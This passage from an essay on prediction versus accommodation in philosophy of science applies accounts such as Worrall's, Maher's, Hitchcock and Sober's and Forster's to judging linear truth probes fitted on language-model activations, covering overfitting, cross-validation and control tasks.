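where λ is the wavelength, D the distance to the screen and d the distance between the slits. With slits half a millimetre apart, a screen one metre away and fringes 1.18 millimetres apart, λ comes out at 0.00059 millimetres, or 590 nanometres. Had the fringes been 1.5 millimetres apart, the same calculation would have given 750 nanometres, and the wave theory would have been no worse off. So the spacing is excellent evidence that sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometres if light is a wave, but it is not evidence that light is a wave.

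When the same light passes through a single slit a tenth of a millimetre wide, the bright central band on the screen should, according to the theory, be 2λD/a wide, where a is the width of the slit. This gives 11.8 millimetres, with no parameters left to adjust. If the measurement agrees, it supports both the 590-nanometre version and the wave theory behind it. Worrall calls this unconditional confirmation.

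Data can also support a theory's core without being used to set any parameters. The planets occasionally appear to reverse direction against the stars. In Copernicus's theory, the earth and the other planets orbit the sun, so a planet appears to reverse when the earth passes it or it passes the earth. Ptolemy's theory put the earth at the centre and could produce the reversals only by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, and adjusting them to fit. The reversals therefore supported Copernicus's theory unconditionally and Ptolemy's only conditionally, although astronomers had known about them for centuries.

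Worrall cares whether a theory needed the data to fix its details, not whether its author happened to use them. This makes him a weak predictivist, since he treats the history of how a theory was built only as a guide to the logical relation between theory and data. His account also agrees with Howson about the urn. The 620 black draws support the figure of 62% on the assumption that every draw has the same probability of being black. If someone had been swapping tickets between draws, the count could have been the same even though the urn might never have held 62% black tickets.

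### The dispute over tuned climate models

Climate scientists face this problem. Their models contain quantities that physics does not determine precisely, such as aerosol forcing, the effect of small airborne particles on the earth's energy balance. They often tune such a quantity by choosing the value that best reproduces past observations. Many hold that those observations cannot then support the model. David Randall and Richard Wood wrote in 2007 that agreement with an observation used for tuning "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

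Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject this as a general rule. They begin with a deliberately simple base model, a straight line with random error:

y(t) = αt + β + error

If α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, the base model has sixteen specific versions. Tuning it means finding which versions make the observed data more probable. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data support one version over another. It is the probability of the data on the first version divided by their probability on the second. Tuning and confirmation are then the same step, and the data are not counted twice. Worrall would agree, because this concerns only support for specific versions.

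Steele and Werndl also argue, more controversially, that Bayesian reasoning allows the data used for tuning to support the base model over a rival base model. Suppose, as an invented example, that one base model has four settings, all equally plausible beforehand, which give the observed temperatures probabilities of 0.40, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01. A rival has four equally plausible settings that give them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The average is 0.125 for the first base model and 0.05 for the rival, so the observations favour the first by a factor of 2.5. The same observations also identify the best setting within each model.

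The averages would have been equal if both base models could accommodate the observations equally easily. The observations could then have been used to tune both models but would have favoured neither, which is roughly what happens with the sodium fringes. So Worrall's claim holds in many cases, but not in all. Steele and Werndl point out that in one formulation he supposes that scientists have already accepted the core. If acceptance means complete certainty, no evidence could raise the core's probability, whether or not anyone had used that evidence for tuning.

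They also concede that climate scientists may be right to distrust tuned models for other reasons. Past data may not be relevant to how well a model will do in a changed climate. Data can also favour one model over another without raising confidence in it against every alternative, including those nobody has formulated. They think strong claims for climate models may often be unwarranted, but not because of double-counting.

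Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, accepts that climate modellers cannot avoid tuning, but defends weak predictivism and sets out conditions under which successful predictions confirm a model more than accommodated data do. His position is largely compatible with Steele and Werndl's. They show that data used for tuning can support a model, and Frisch claims that unused data may support it more.

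### What labelled facts support in a probe

None of these philosophers discusses truth probes, so this is an inference from their accounts. The closest counterpart to Worrall's core is the assumption that the language model represents truth along some direction at a given layer, and that the fitting procedure finds it. The 4,096 numbers in w are the free parameters, and the labelled claims fix them. If that assumption is correct, the labels help to locate the truth direction, much as we can use the fringes to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The labels offer much less support for the assumption that the direction found by fitting represents truth.

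The fit to the 200 claims is weak evidence by itself. Two hundred activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions are normally spread out enough that the team could find a w to match any assignment of "true" and "false", as long as each label occurs at least once. It could shuffle its labels at random and still find a vector that got all 200 right. A penalty on large weights makes this harder, and is one reason a probe might score 190 instead. But when the procedure can fit any labels, a good fit is certain in both of Mayo's senses.

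A probe that had only memorised shuffled labels would get about half of the held-out claims right, so it would almost never score 450 out of 478. By Mayo's criterion, the hypothesis that the direction tracks something that goes with the labels on statements like these has therefore passed a severe test. The held-out claims are use-novel, but they do not severely test whether the direction tracks truth, because an aliased feature such as informed opinion would have scored just as well. Mayo argues that in science generally, novelty and severity can each occur without the other.

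The labelled facts give the truth hypothesis some support. Suppose that before fitting the probe, the team thinks there is a 40% chance that it will track nothing useful, and a 20% chance each that it will track truth, informed opinion or plausibility. A high held-out score almost eliminates the first possibility and raises each of the other three to about 33%, so truth becomes more probable, but its odds against each rival stay the same. The calculation also leaves out any truth-like feature that the team has not thought of, which is the problem Steele and Werndl raise about unformulated climate models.

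Testing the probe on negated statements would be the equivalent of the single-slit experiment, because it checks a consequence of the core that the fitting did not guarantee. If w represents truth, a probe fitted only on plain statements should also score true negated statements above false ones. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues failed this test in some early layers, which counts against the claim that those directions represent truth in general. Passing would have been evidence that the probes track truth rather than a feature that ignores the word "not", but it would not have distinguished truth from informed opinion, which also reverses under negation.

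Mayo's criterion also applies to the drug trial, where the team could reach the same vector w in two ways. If the team includes the trial's result in its fitting data, the fitted probe will probably match that result even if it mostly tracks informed opinion, because 4,096 adjustable numbers can easily fit one more label. If the result arrives a month after the fitting, a probe for informed opinion will probably get it wrong. The trial is therefore a more severe test in the second case. The date matters here only because it affects how easily a probe for something other than truth could have matched the result. A Bayesian may still object that the team ends up with the same vector either way.

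## What does a successful prediction reveal about how a hypothesis was found?

Weak predictivists have to explain what a successful prediction indicates. The best-known answer is that it indicates a reliable method. Maher (1988) supports this answer with a coin-tossing example in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*.

### Maher's coin tosses

Someone tosses a coin 99 times while a subject writes down the results, which look random. When asked for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, the subject reads back the 99 results and predicts heads for the 100th. In a separate experiment, another subject predicts all 100 outcomes in advance. Her first 99 predictions are correct, and her prediction for the 100th is also heads.

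Both subjects make the same claim, and it agrees with the 99 known results. But the people Maher asked thought the predictor was almost certain to be right about the 100th toss, and they gave the accommodator about an even chance. The accommodator is probably guessing the 100th toss, whereas the predictor's 99 correct calls are strong evidence that the predictor has some way of knowing the results in advance.

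Bayes' theorem shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose that a subject's method is either perfect or no better than guessing, and let r be the probability, before any tosses, that it is perfect. A perfect method is certain to call n tosses correctly, while a guesser does so with probability 1/2ⁿ. After n correct calls, the probability that the method is perfect is

r / (r + (1 − r)/2ⁿ)

If r is 0.001 and the subject has called ten tosses correctly, this comes to about 0.51. The probability that the next call is right is then 0.51 + 0.49 × ½, or about 0.75. An accommodator who has seen the ten tosses can repeat them whatever her method is, so the probability that it is perfect stays at 0.001, and her next call is right with probability 0.5005. Five correct predictions would raise the probability of a perfect method to only 0.03, while twenty would raise it to 0.999.

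Maher proves a more general result in two steps. He first shows that, given certain assumptions, a method is more likely to be reliable if its hypothesis predicted the evidence than if it accommodated it. Let q be the probability that the method is reliable, and δ the probability that the hypothesis is true if the method is random. The hypothesis then has a probability of

q + (1 − q)δ

Since δ is the same in both cases and q is higher for the predictor, the predictor's hypothesis is more probable.

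### What the result depends on

Dellsén counts twelve assumptions in Maher's proof. Several of them mark real limits on the result:

- Nobody is already certain whether the method is reliable. If r is 0 or 1, no run of successes can change it.
- The hypothesis is not already certain. If δ is 1, there is nothing for a better method to add.
- Whether the subject saw the data is not itself a clue. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin beforehand and runs the accommodation version whenever the 100th toss was heads. Anyone who knew this would trust the accommodator's call of heads.
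- A reliable method is at least as likely as a random one to commit itself about the evidence in advance. Otherwise the mere fact that someone made a prediction would count against her method.

The assumption that methods are either perfect or random is a simplification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher dropped it in a 1990 paper, allowing methods to have any degree of reliability, and still derived the advantage for prediction.

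Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, recalls a case in which r is zero. If enough computers print different sequences of ones and zeros, one is certain to match 99 coin tosses, even though none can predict the tosses. For ten tosses, 1,024 computers are enough. Anyone who then picks the winner has used the tosses to choose it, so by the earlier definitions this is accommodation, even though the computer printed its sequence first. Syrjänen argues that science is similar in that some novel successes will occur anyway when many competing researchers make many attempts over a long period, so a novel success is an unreliable sign of truth.

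### Howson and Franklin's objection

Howson and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin accepted the result for coins in 1991, and derived it more simply than Maher had, but denied that science works this way. Hudson quotes their argument at length in *Howson on Novel Prediction* (2006). In the coin case, knowing that her method is reliable doesn't help us predict the 100th toss until we know what she called. In science, they claimed, the method is the theory itself. Their example is the periodic table, which Mendeleev used to predict new elements. If the table is correct, those elements exist whether or not he knew of them when he drew it up, so finding them supports the table equally either way.

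They asked readers to imagine that Mendeleev published his table after chemists had discovered the elements, and later revealed that he had worked it out before the discoveries. They thought it absurd that this biographical fact should change how well the evidence supports the table.

Maher (1993), in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction*, rejected the objection and maintained that predicted evidence typically confirms a hypothesis more than accommodated evidence does. His original paper had already described Mendeleev's method differently, as the practice of looking for patterns in the properties of the elements, which could have produced a different table. On that description, the autobiography matters, because correct predictions are evidence that the practice works and a table adjusted to fit the new elements is not. Hudson adds that it matters whether knowing about the discoveries would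 have influenced the table, and that their date is irrelevant in itself.

Howson replies that Hudson misread the 1991 paper and made elementary mistakes. At least one charge is correct. Hudson says that the 99 results are much more probable if the subject has advance information than if she doesn't, but also that learning the results leaves the probability of her having it unchanged, and these claims are inconsistent. The mistake doesn't settle whether science resembles the coin case, because that depends on what we count as the method. John Worrall raises a different objection to Maher in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014). He argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own.

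The team choosing among truth probes could take the "method" to be either the finished vector w or the procedure used to fit it. If the method is w, the claim that w tracks truth has the same implications for the drug trial no matter when the team fitted w. If the method is the fitting procedure, a correct prediction is evidence about what sort of vectors the procedure tends to produce. The second description seems more useful when the team is unsure what w tracks, because how it obtained w is then one of the few clues available. Evidence about the procedure would also bear on the next probe fitted the same way.

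### Lange's alternating tosses

The philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of the coin case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In his version, the first 99 tosses strictly alternate, starting with tails. One subject predicts them, another sees them first, and both continue the pattern by predicting heads for the 100th. We now trust the two subjects about equally. Lange concludes that the original difference in trust was not due to prediction as such.

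He explains it using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a claim whose parts are so unrelated that establishing one gives no reason to believe the rest. "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number" is an example. A random-looking list of 99 results with "heads" added at the end appears to be another. But if someone predicts the whole list correctly, we suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the results, and the first 99 then become evidence about the last. In the alternating sequence, we can already see what connects the results.

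Lange thinks that building theories around known evidence tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions. For example, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz added to his electrodynamics the hypothesis that moving bodies contract, to explain why optical experiments had failed to detect motion through the aether. Evidence for one was not evidence for the other, and Lange believes this is essentially why Einstein rejected the addition as ad hoc.

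Maher's formula can account for the altered case. After 99 alternating tosses, a subject with no special method can continue the pattern and will probably be right. That makes δ close to 1, say 0.99, and leaves the predictor an advantage of at most one percentage point. Lange's example therefore shows where the predictor's advantage becomes negligible, but it doesn't show that reliability is the wrong explanation in the original case. Maher still takes the original success to reveal something about the predictor's method, while Lange takes it to reveal something about the hypothesis.

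### Fudging

Peter Lipton's explanation is that theorists may fudge a theory to make it fit an awkward fact. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the new fact but conflicted with the belief that nothing weighs less than zero, and with the known fact that many other substances lose weight when burned. A theorist who doesn't know about an awkward fact has no reason to fudge a theory to fit it.

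Lipton argues that a theory's history is useful even when scientists can examine the theory itself for fudging, because they are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is. A scientist who fudges a theory may sincerely think the result is natural when colleagues can see that it isn't. So knowing that a theory accommodated a fact can be a useful warning, and knowing that it predicted the fact can be some reassurance.

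### White's archer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a theory entails a fact is a matter of logic and has no causal explanation, but the theorist's choice of a theory that entails the fact does need explaining. On this view, a popular argument for predictivism is mistaken in claiming that if nobody built a theory to fit a fact, only the theory's truth can explain the fit.

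Roger White suggested in 2003 that a theory may fit the data either because the theorist designed it to fit or because her way of selecting theories is reliably aimed at the truth. A fit is evidence that she selects theories reliably unless she designed it, just as a bull's-eye is evidence of good aim unless someone moved the target to where the arrow landed.

So far this is close to Maher's view, but White goes further. He claims that prediction would keep some of its advantage even for an observer who had all the evidence and background knowledge available to the scientific community at the time. How reliably someone arrives at theories depends on factors such as the accuracy of instruments, human perception and the principles used to weigh evidence. Even fully informed scientists may be unsure how reliable these are, so they can still learn something from successful predictions.

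White calls this strong predictivism. By the definitions given earlier, it is better classed as weak, because the prediction counts only as a sign of reliable selection, although that sign remains useful after we learn what the theorist knew and did. Douglas and Magnus question why we should judge prediction from the standpoint of perfect information, since no scientist ever has it. They also doubt that prediction is always a sign of the same thing, and suggest that it can offer different kinds of assurance in different settings.

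### Barnes on endorsement

Eric Barnes thinks the important event is the endorsement of a theory, not its construction. A person endorses a theory, in Barnes's sense, by publicly giving it a probability that is at least as high as the evaluator's own and high enough that the endorser would gain credibility if the theory succeeded. A known fact is novel relative to an endorser if the endorsement did not rest on observations of that fact, regardless of how anyone arrived at the theory.

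Barnes compares Peter, who endorses a theory without relying on a certain observation, with Alex, who relies on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose both are careful reasoners and 80% confident in the theory, and the observation is three times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Alex has already counted the observation and would have been 57% confident without it. Peter hasn't counted it and should become 92% confident when he learns of it. An evaluator who trusts them equally should therefore end up more confident after hearing from Peter, whose other reasons for the theory must be stronger than Alex's. When the observation agrees with the theory, it also supports the background beliefs that led Peter to endorse the theory.

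Evaluators have another reason to value prediction when endorsers are less careful. Someone who accommodates the data may overstate the theory's probability, perhaps under social pressure to support the theory. *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a review of Barnes's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that the absence of an endorsement can matter too.

Only a truth probe's developers can endorse it, because the probe's score of 0.88 is just the output of a formula. Suppose that the team backs candidate A before the drug trial's results are out because it has evidence that A distinguishes truth from informed opinion. If A turns out to be right about the trial, that supports the team's reasoning as well as the probe. If the team fitted three candidates and backed none of them, the result still favours A over B, but it doesn't support anyone's reasons for choosing A. But when the team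 has published its reasons in full, evaluators can assess them directly and have less need to infer their quality from the team's confidence.

### Dellsén's advantage for accommodation

All these arguments assume that the data are correct. Dellsén points out that data can be wrong, and that one source of error, manipulation by the scientist, is more likely to affect predicted results. A scientist who has already predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree with it. One who hasn't yet formed the hypothesis cannot manipulate data to support it, and can honestly get a good fit by adjusting the hypothesis to the data.

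Such manipulation need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, after seeing sparks that seemed slightly brighter than expected. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect. N-rays do not exist, though Blondlot and at least some of the others probably believed in them. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, by contrast, invented data from semiconductor experiments that never took place, and was caught in 2002 because different data sets contained identical noise. Dellsén also cites Daniele Fanelli's 2009 analysis of surveys, in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

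To work out how doubts about data affect a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If p is the probability that the data D are accurate, the new probability of the hypothesis H should be

P(H given D) × p + P(H given not-D) × (1 − p)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. Someone who is 99% sure that accommodated data are accurate should give H a probability of 0.795. Someone who is only 90% sure that otherwise identical predicted data are accurate should give it 0.75.

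This is compatible with weak predictivism because prediction can be a sign of a better method while accommodation is a sign of more trustworthy data. If Maher's is the only correct version of predictivism, accommodation is better overall when we already know how reliable the method is but are unsure about the data. Prediction is better when we gathered the data ourselves and don't know how reliable the method is. Dellsén thinks both advantages are usually present, with no obvious way to tell which is greater.

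The weakness in this argument is that Dellsén defines prediction by whether the scientist used the data to build the hypothesis, but the motive to manipulate data depends on whether the hypothesis came first. Le Verrier could not have adjusted his figures for Mercury to suit Einstein's later theory. Data that already existed but played no part in building the hypothesis can therefore have both advantages.

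For truth probes, the doubtful data would usually be the labels on new questions. If the team hopes that candidate A is the truth probe, it may choose questions that suit A or interpret an ambiguous trial result in A's favour. It could not have done this with labels that someone else fixed before A existed. To guard against such bias, the team could ask people who have not seen the candidates' answers to choose the questions and judge the outcomes, whereas publishing the fitting code would not help.

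### Knowing the code without knowing the reliability

Suppose now that an outsider has the code, the 200 claims, the activations and the random seed, and can rerun the fitting procedure to get exactly the same 4,096 numbers.

This largely removes Lipton's worry about fudging by a theorist. A theorist's preferences don't affect the fitting, because the formula for logistic regression specifies exactly how to trade fit against anything else. People can still fudge the choices around it, for instance by trying several layers and sets of claims and reporting only the combination with the best results. A complete record would show this too, so outsiders would not need a successful prediction to reassure them. The procedure might still overfit, but overfitting doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves.

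Maher's argument can still apply when a procedure is open. Prediction has no advantage once we know how reliable a method is, but we can know every step of a procedure without knowing how often it leads to the truth. The team knows that its procedure finds a direction that separates familiar true claims from familiar false ones, but not whether that direction will follow truth or informed opinion when experts are wrong. That depends on how the language model represents the two. White's argument fits this situation well, although he was writing about scientists, because an outsider can know everything the team did and still be unsure how well the procedure works on hard questions.

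Maher's calculation can be adapted to show how much a few predictions might help. Suppose the team gives candidate A a one-in-three chance of tracking truth. On a set of difficult questions, a truth probe would be right 90% of the time and a probe for anything else only half the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the answers as independent. If A correctly predicts five answers, the odds that it tracks truth rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19, from 2 to 1 against to about 9 to 1 in favour. That is a probability of roughly 90%. If the team had instead used the five answers to fit A, the odds would have barely changed.

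Lange's argument raises the question of how far such a success extends. A single vector produces all of a probe's answers, so they are not literally a list of unrelated claims. But "A is right about familiar facts" and "A is right where experts are wrong" could still form an arbitrary conjunction, because a probe for informed opinion satisfies only the first part. Correct answers about familiar facts therefore give no reason to expect A to do better than that probe where experts are wrong. Correct predictions about drug trials where experts were mistaken do give such a reason, but it may not extend to archaeology if the model represents the two subjects differently.

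The calculation also applies only to a candidate the team chose beforehand. If 1,024 candidates in effect guess independently on hard questions, on average one will get ten in a row right. A team that keeps that candidate is like someone who picks the winning computer in Howson's example. Even with the complete code for all 1,024, the team would still need new questions to find out whether the winner was lucky.

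## Is the advantage of prediction a protection against overfitting?

A probe can match its data by luck even when it wasn't chosen from among many probes, because the fitting procedure itself searches an enormous number of vectors and keeps the best one. Hitchcock and Sober base their weak predictivism on this danger of overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against it. If so, a successful prediction has extra value mainly for people who don't know whether the hypothesis's author took precautions.

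### Fitting curves to noisy data

Their basic example is drawing a curve through points on a graph. Measurements contain errors, so even the true curve misses most of the points slightly. A polynomial with n adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through n points, provided no two share a horizontal position. But it fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it usually predicts further measurements badly.

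Forster (2006), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Empirical Success*, uses astronomy to show why good fit is not enough. Copernicus built planetary orbits out of circles moving on circles. Adding a circle can never worsen the best available fit, since its radius can be set to zero, and enough circles can approximate any orbit as closely as one likes. Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right, so for any set of observations, some Copernican scheme fits better than Kepler's laws do, but nobody thinks this makes it the better theory.

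Hitchcock and Sober assume that the goal is predictive accuracy, which is a property of a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines. To measure it, imagine drawing a sample, finding the member of the family that fits it best, and checking how well that curve fits new data from the same source. Predictive accuracy is the average result over many repetitions. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, a single sample is enough for an unbiased estimate of it:

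log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here M is the family, L(M) is the member that makes the data most probable, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. This is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). In this form, a higher score is better.

The penalty k is needed because the same data are used to select the best curve and to measure how good it is. Suppose that every measurement is an unknown constant μ plus a random error with a variance of 1. The best-fitting estimate of μ is the sample mean. The sum of squared errors around that mean is smaller than the sum around μ, by 1 on average. In a new sample of the same size, the sum around the old mean is larger than the sum around μ, again by 1 on average. For normally distributed errors, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the sum of squares. On average, the estimate's log-likelihood is therefore half a unit higher than that of μ on the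 old data and half a unit lower on the new data. The total gap is 1 for one parameter, and under Akaike's conditions each further parameter adds another 1.

Suppose the best straight line through 20 points has a log-likelihood of −24, and the best curve with eight coefficients has −20. The line has two parameters, so subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives −26 for the line and −28 for the curve. The curve's six extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by only 4, so the line has the better AIC score.

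### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data, D. Penny fits a theory to the first part, D1, and then accurately predicts the rest, D2. Annie fits hers to all of D. The question is whose theory will do better on future data. Syrjänen sets out the five versions of the case that they consider:

| What we know | Whom to trust | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Penny and Annie proposed the same theory, though not what it is. | Both equally | Identical theories make identical predictions. |
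| We have both theories and can compute their AIC scores. | Whoever has the higher score | The score estimates predictive accuracy directly, so the history adds nothing. |
| The theories are hidden. Annie's fits D exactly. Penny's fits D1 exactly and predicted D2 well. | Penny | Both probably overfitted, but Penny could not overfit data she didn't have. |
| Both used AIC, Penny on D1 and Annie on D. | Annie | They took the same precaution, and Annie used more data. |
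| We know neither the theories nor how Penny and Annie chose them. | Penny | Her success suggests that she avoided overfitting, and we have no such evidence about Annie. |

When the methods are hidden, the case for Penny depends on likelihoods. One way to write it uses two inequalities:

- Pr(Penny predicts D2 well | she balanced fit against simplicity) > Pr(Penny predicts D2 well | she overfitted D1)
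- Pr(Annie fits D well | she balanced fit against simplicity) ≤ Pr(Annie fits D well | she overfitted D)

Suppose we initially think Penny and Annie are each as likely to have overfitted as to have used a balanced method. If Penny had a 60% chance of success with a balanced method and a 15% chance with overfitting, the likelihood ratio is 4, and her success raises the probability that she used a balanced method from 50% to 80%. Annie's good fit cannot raise the probability that she used one above 50%, because overfitting produces good fits at least as reliably as a balanced method does.

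The size of Penny's advantage depends on the data. If the points in D2 lie between those in D1 and the errors are small, an overfitted curve may predict them almost as well as a sensible one. If D1 is very small, even a balanced method may predict badly. As Syrjänen notes, Wang-Yen Lee argued in 2013 that prediction has an advantage in even fewer cases than Hitchcock and Sober claimed.

Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often scientists are in each of these situations. Syrjänen points out that scientific papers normally report both results and methods, so cases with hidden theories are unusual. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists are often unsure whether the assumptions behind AIC hold, so a successful prediction can reassure them even when everything is public. They add that the argument concerns inferences from data to a pattern in the data, such as a curve or the width of a desk,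 and not theories in any strong sense. Hitchcock and Sober hope to extend it to such theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat the claim that the sun is at the centre, or that the earth is, as a family of theories with adjustable parameters for the details.

### Forster's case for cross-validation

Forster thinks AIC is a good idea with limited scope. Nobody has proved that Akaike's conditions hold for Copernican astronomy, for example. Akaike's theorem also doesn't apply when there are at least as many adjustable parameters as data points, which is when overfitting is most obvious.

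Truth probes are often in that position. Suppose someone ignores the restriction and computes AIC for a probe with 4,096 adjustable parameters that fits 1,000 statements perfectly. Its log-likelihood can be as close to 0 as we like, so its score is about −4,096. Guessing by coin flip has no adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of 1,000 × ln(½), or about −693. AIC would therefore rank coin flipping above any such probe, even one that later classified thousands of new statements correctly.

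Forster's alternative is leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one data point, fits the family to the others, and records the squared error when the resulting curve predicts the missing point. It repeats this for every point and averages the errors. For example, the best fit of the family y = βx to the two points (1, 2) and (2, 2) has β = 1.2, with squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Without the first point, β is 1 and the squared error in predicting that point is 1. Without the second, β is 2 and the error is 4. The average of these two errors is 2.5, which is a better measure than 0.40 of how well this family predicts.

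Forster proves that, with least-squares fitting, the error for a point is never smaller when the point is left out than when it is included. The difference shows how much of the fit to that point came from accommodating it. A family with two parameters, such as all straight lines, can fit two points perfectly. If either point is left out, infinitely many lines pass through the other, so the family makes no definite prediction. Forster concludes that the perfect fit is no empirical success at all. When Akaike's conditions hold, leaving points out gives approximately the same answer as Akaike's method.

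On this account, accommodation is a problem because it uses the data twice, and leaving a point out corrects for this even if the scientist has known about that point for years. Unlike Lipton's worry about fudging, this problem does not depend on the scientist's motives.

If the drug trial's result is already known, the team can likewise leave it out, fit the probe to the other claims and see how the probe labels the statement about the drug. For detecting overfitting, this test is as good as waiting for a future trial, provided that nobody chose the layer, the penalty on large weights or the other claims with the result in mind. Someone who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best cross-validation score breaks this condition and needs further data to test that setting.

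### Is it better to collect more data?

Syrjänen argues that philosophers have exaggerated how much prediction helps against overfitting. Suppose one researcher fits and cross-validates a model on 200 data points, then successfully predicts another 200 gathered independently. A second researcher fits and cross-validates an equally simple model on all 400. Both have used the same amount of evidence from the same two sources. Syrjänen sees no compelling reason to prefer the first model, and thinks the second may be better because more data went into fitting it. Even when we don't know which methods the researchers used, a model fitted to 500 points is probably a better choice than one fitted to 100 that has predicted 100 more.

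Syrjänen cites a 2017 paper by the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall, who recommend larger samples, cross-validation and models constrained by prior knowledge. They do not list novel prediction among their remedies. Relying on prediction also has problems. A model fitted to a small sample is likely to predict badly, so scientists may rarely get the successes that the philosophers assume in their examples. And many questionable research practices particularly affect predicted results, a concern that overlaps with Dellsén's argument about manipulated data.

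These comparisons depend on what the extra data are like. One of Syrjänen's own examples is a study that estimated people's ages from brain scans. Cross-validation gave an error of about four years, but the error was about twice as large on scans taken in another country with a different scanner. Adding some of the new scans to the training data improved the results, which supports Syrjänen's recommendation to train on varied data. But the researchers found the problem by testing the model on scans it had not been fitted to, and cross-validation on the original scans had not revealed it.

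Syrjänen also observes that background knowledge can protect scientists from accidental patterns. If a psychologist searching through data finds that people who are confident in their abilities are more indecisive, colleagues will suspect a fluke. Background knowledge gives researchers little protection when they fit truth probes, because a vector of 4,096 numbers looks just as plausible whether or not it fits accidents of the sample. They therefore depend more heavily on tests with new data.

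### How easily a linear probe can fit random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an American information theorist, worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. Take n points in d dimensions and a classifier that labels each point according to whether w·h is above or below zero. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points "true" or "false". If the points are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer is linearly independent, the number of labellings that some w reproduces perfectly is

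2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In two dimensions, this gives 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In general:

- if n is no larger than d, every labelling is possible;
- if n is 2d, exactly half are possible.

For a probe with 4,096 dimensions, the halfway point is 8,192 statements. The proportion then falls very quickly, and at 9,000 statements fewer than one labelling in 10¹⁶ is possible. With 1,000 statements, all of them are. (Subtracting the average activation first, as in the recipe described earlier, normally rules out only the two labellings in which every statement gets the same label.)

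So a perfect fit to 1,000 statements, or to the team's 200, is no evidence that the probe has found anything. A perfect fit to 9,000 would be strong evidence that the labels are related to something in the activations, although it would not show what.

### Penalties and control tasks

Cover's result concerns which labellings a probe could fit if its weights could be any size. But researchers usually penalise large weights, which is called regularisation. The fitting procedure then minimises the errors plus λ|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

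This penalizes the use of some directions much more than others. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. To change the sum w·h by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.1 in the first direction, which adds 0.01λ to the penalty, or a weight of 10 in the second, which adds 100λ. Fitting random labels usually requires combining many small peculiarities of individual statements, so a suitable penalty discourages it. The probe still has 4,096 adjustable numbers, but it can no longer use them all freely. Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation.

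One way to check whether the penalty is strong enough is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe with the same λ. The probe's fit to the real labels is informative if it matches 96% of them but only 60% of the shuffled ones, and uninformative if it matches 96% of both.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding check called a control task. They were studying probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could label new sentences correctly only by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that several popular probes were not very selective.

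For a truth probe, the team could give each city a random label and fit the probe to statements that carry their city's label. If the probe then predicts the random labels of new statements about the same cities, it is flexible enough to memorise cities. In that case, the held-out statements should be about cities absent from the fitting data.

### Benign overfitting

A classifier can sometimes fit all the noise in its training data and still do well on new examples. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it is one reason counting parameters can be misleading.

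Suppose one of the 1,000 statements has the wrong label. Its activation will have some component that the others mostly lack, and the fitting procedure can add just enough of that component to w to give the statement its wrong label. Two directions chosen at random in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. If this component and the corresponding component of a new statement point in random directions and are similar in size, a correction that changes the mislabelled statement's w·h by 4 will change the new statement's by only about 0.06. The probe then memorises the wrong label while barely changing its other answers. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the effect on other answers may be larger.

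The four errors in the team's 200 labels seemed to favour the probe for informed opinion over the probe for truth, but a probe that mainly tracks truth could also match all 200 labels by memorising those errors. The probe's performance on other questions that informed people get wrong would be better evidence, because it could not have memorised those answers.

*What is overfitting?*, a short abstract for a philosophy talk, attributes some of the confusion about overfitting to the word's two meanings. It can mean that a model does much worse on new data than on its training data, or that a simpler model would do better on new data. Benign overfitting is surprising only to someone who expects simpler models to do better. The abstract argues that simplicity is a stand-in for how well the evidence supports a model, and that no general method can measure this support. This is a reason to judge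 probes by their performance on held-out data instead of their number of parameters.

### What held-out data cannot reveal

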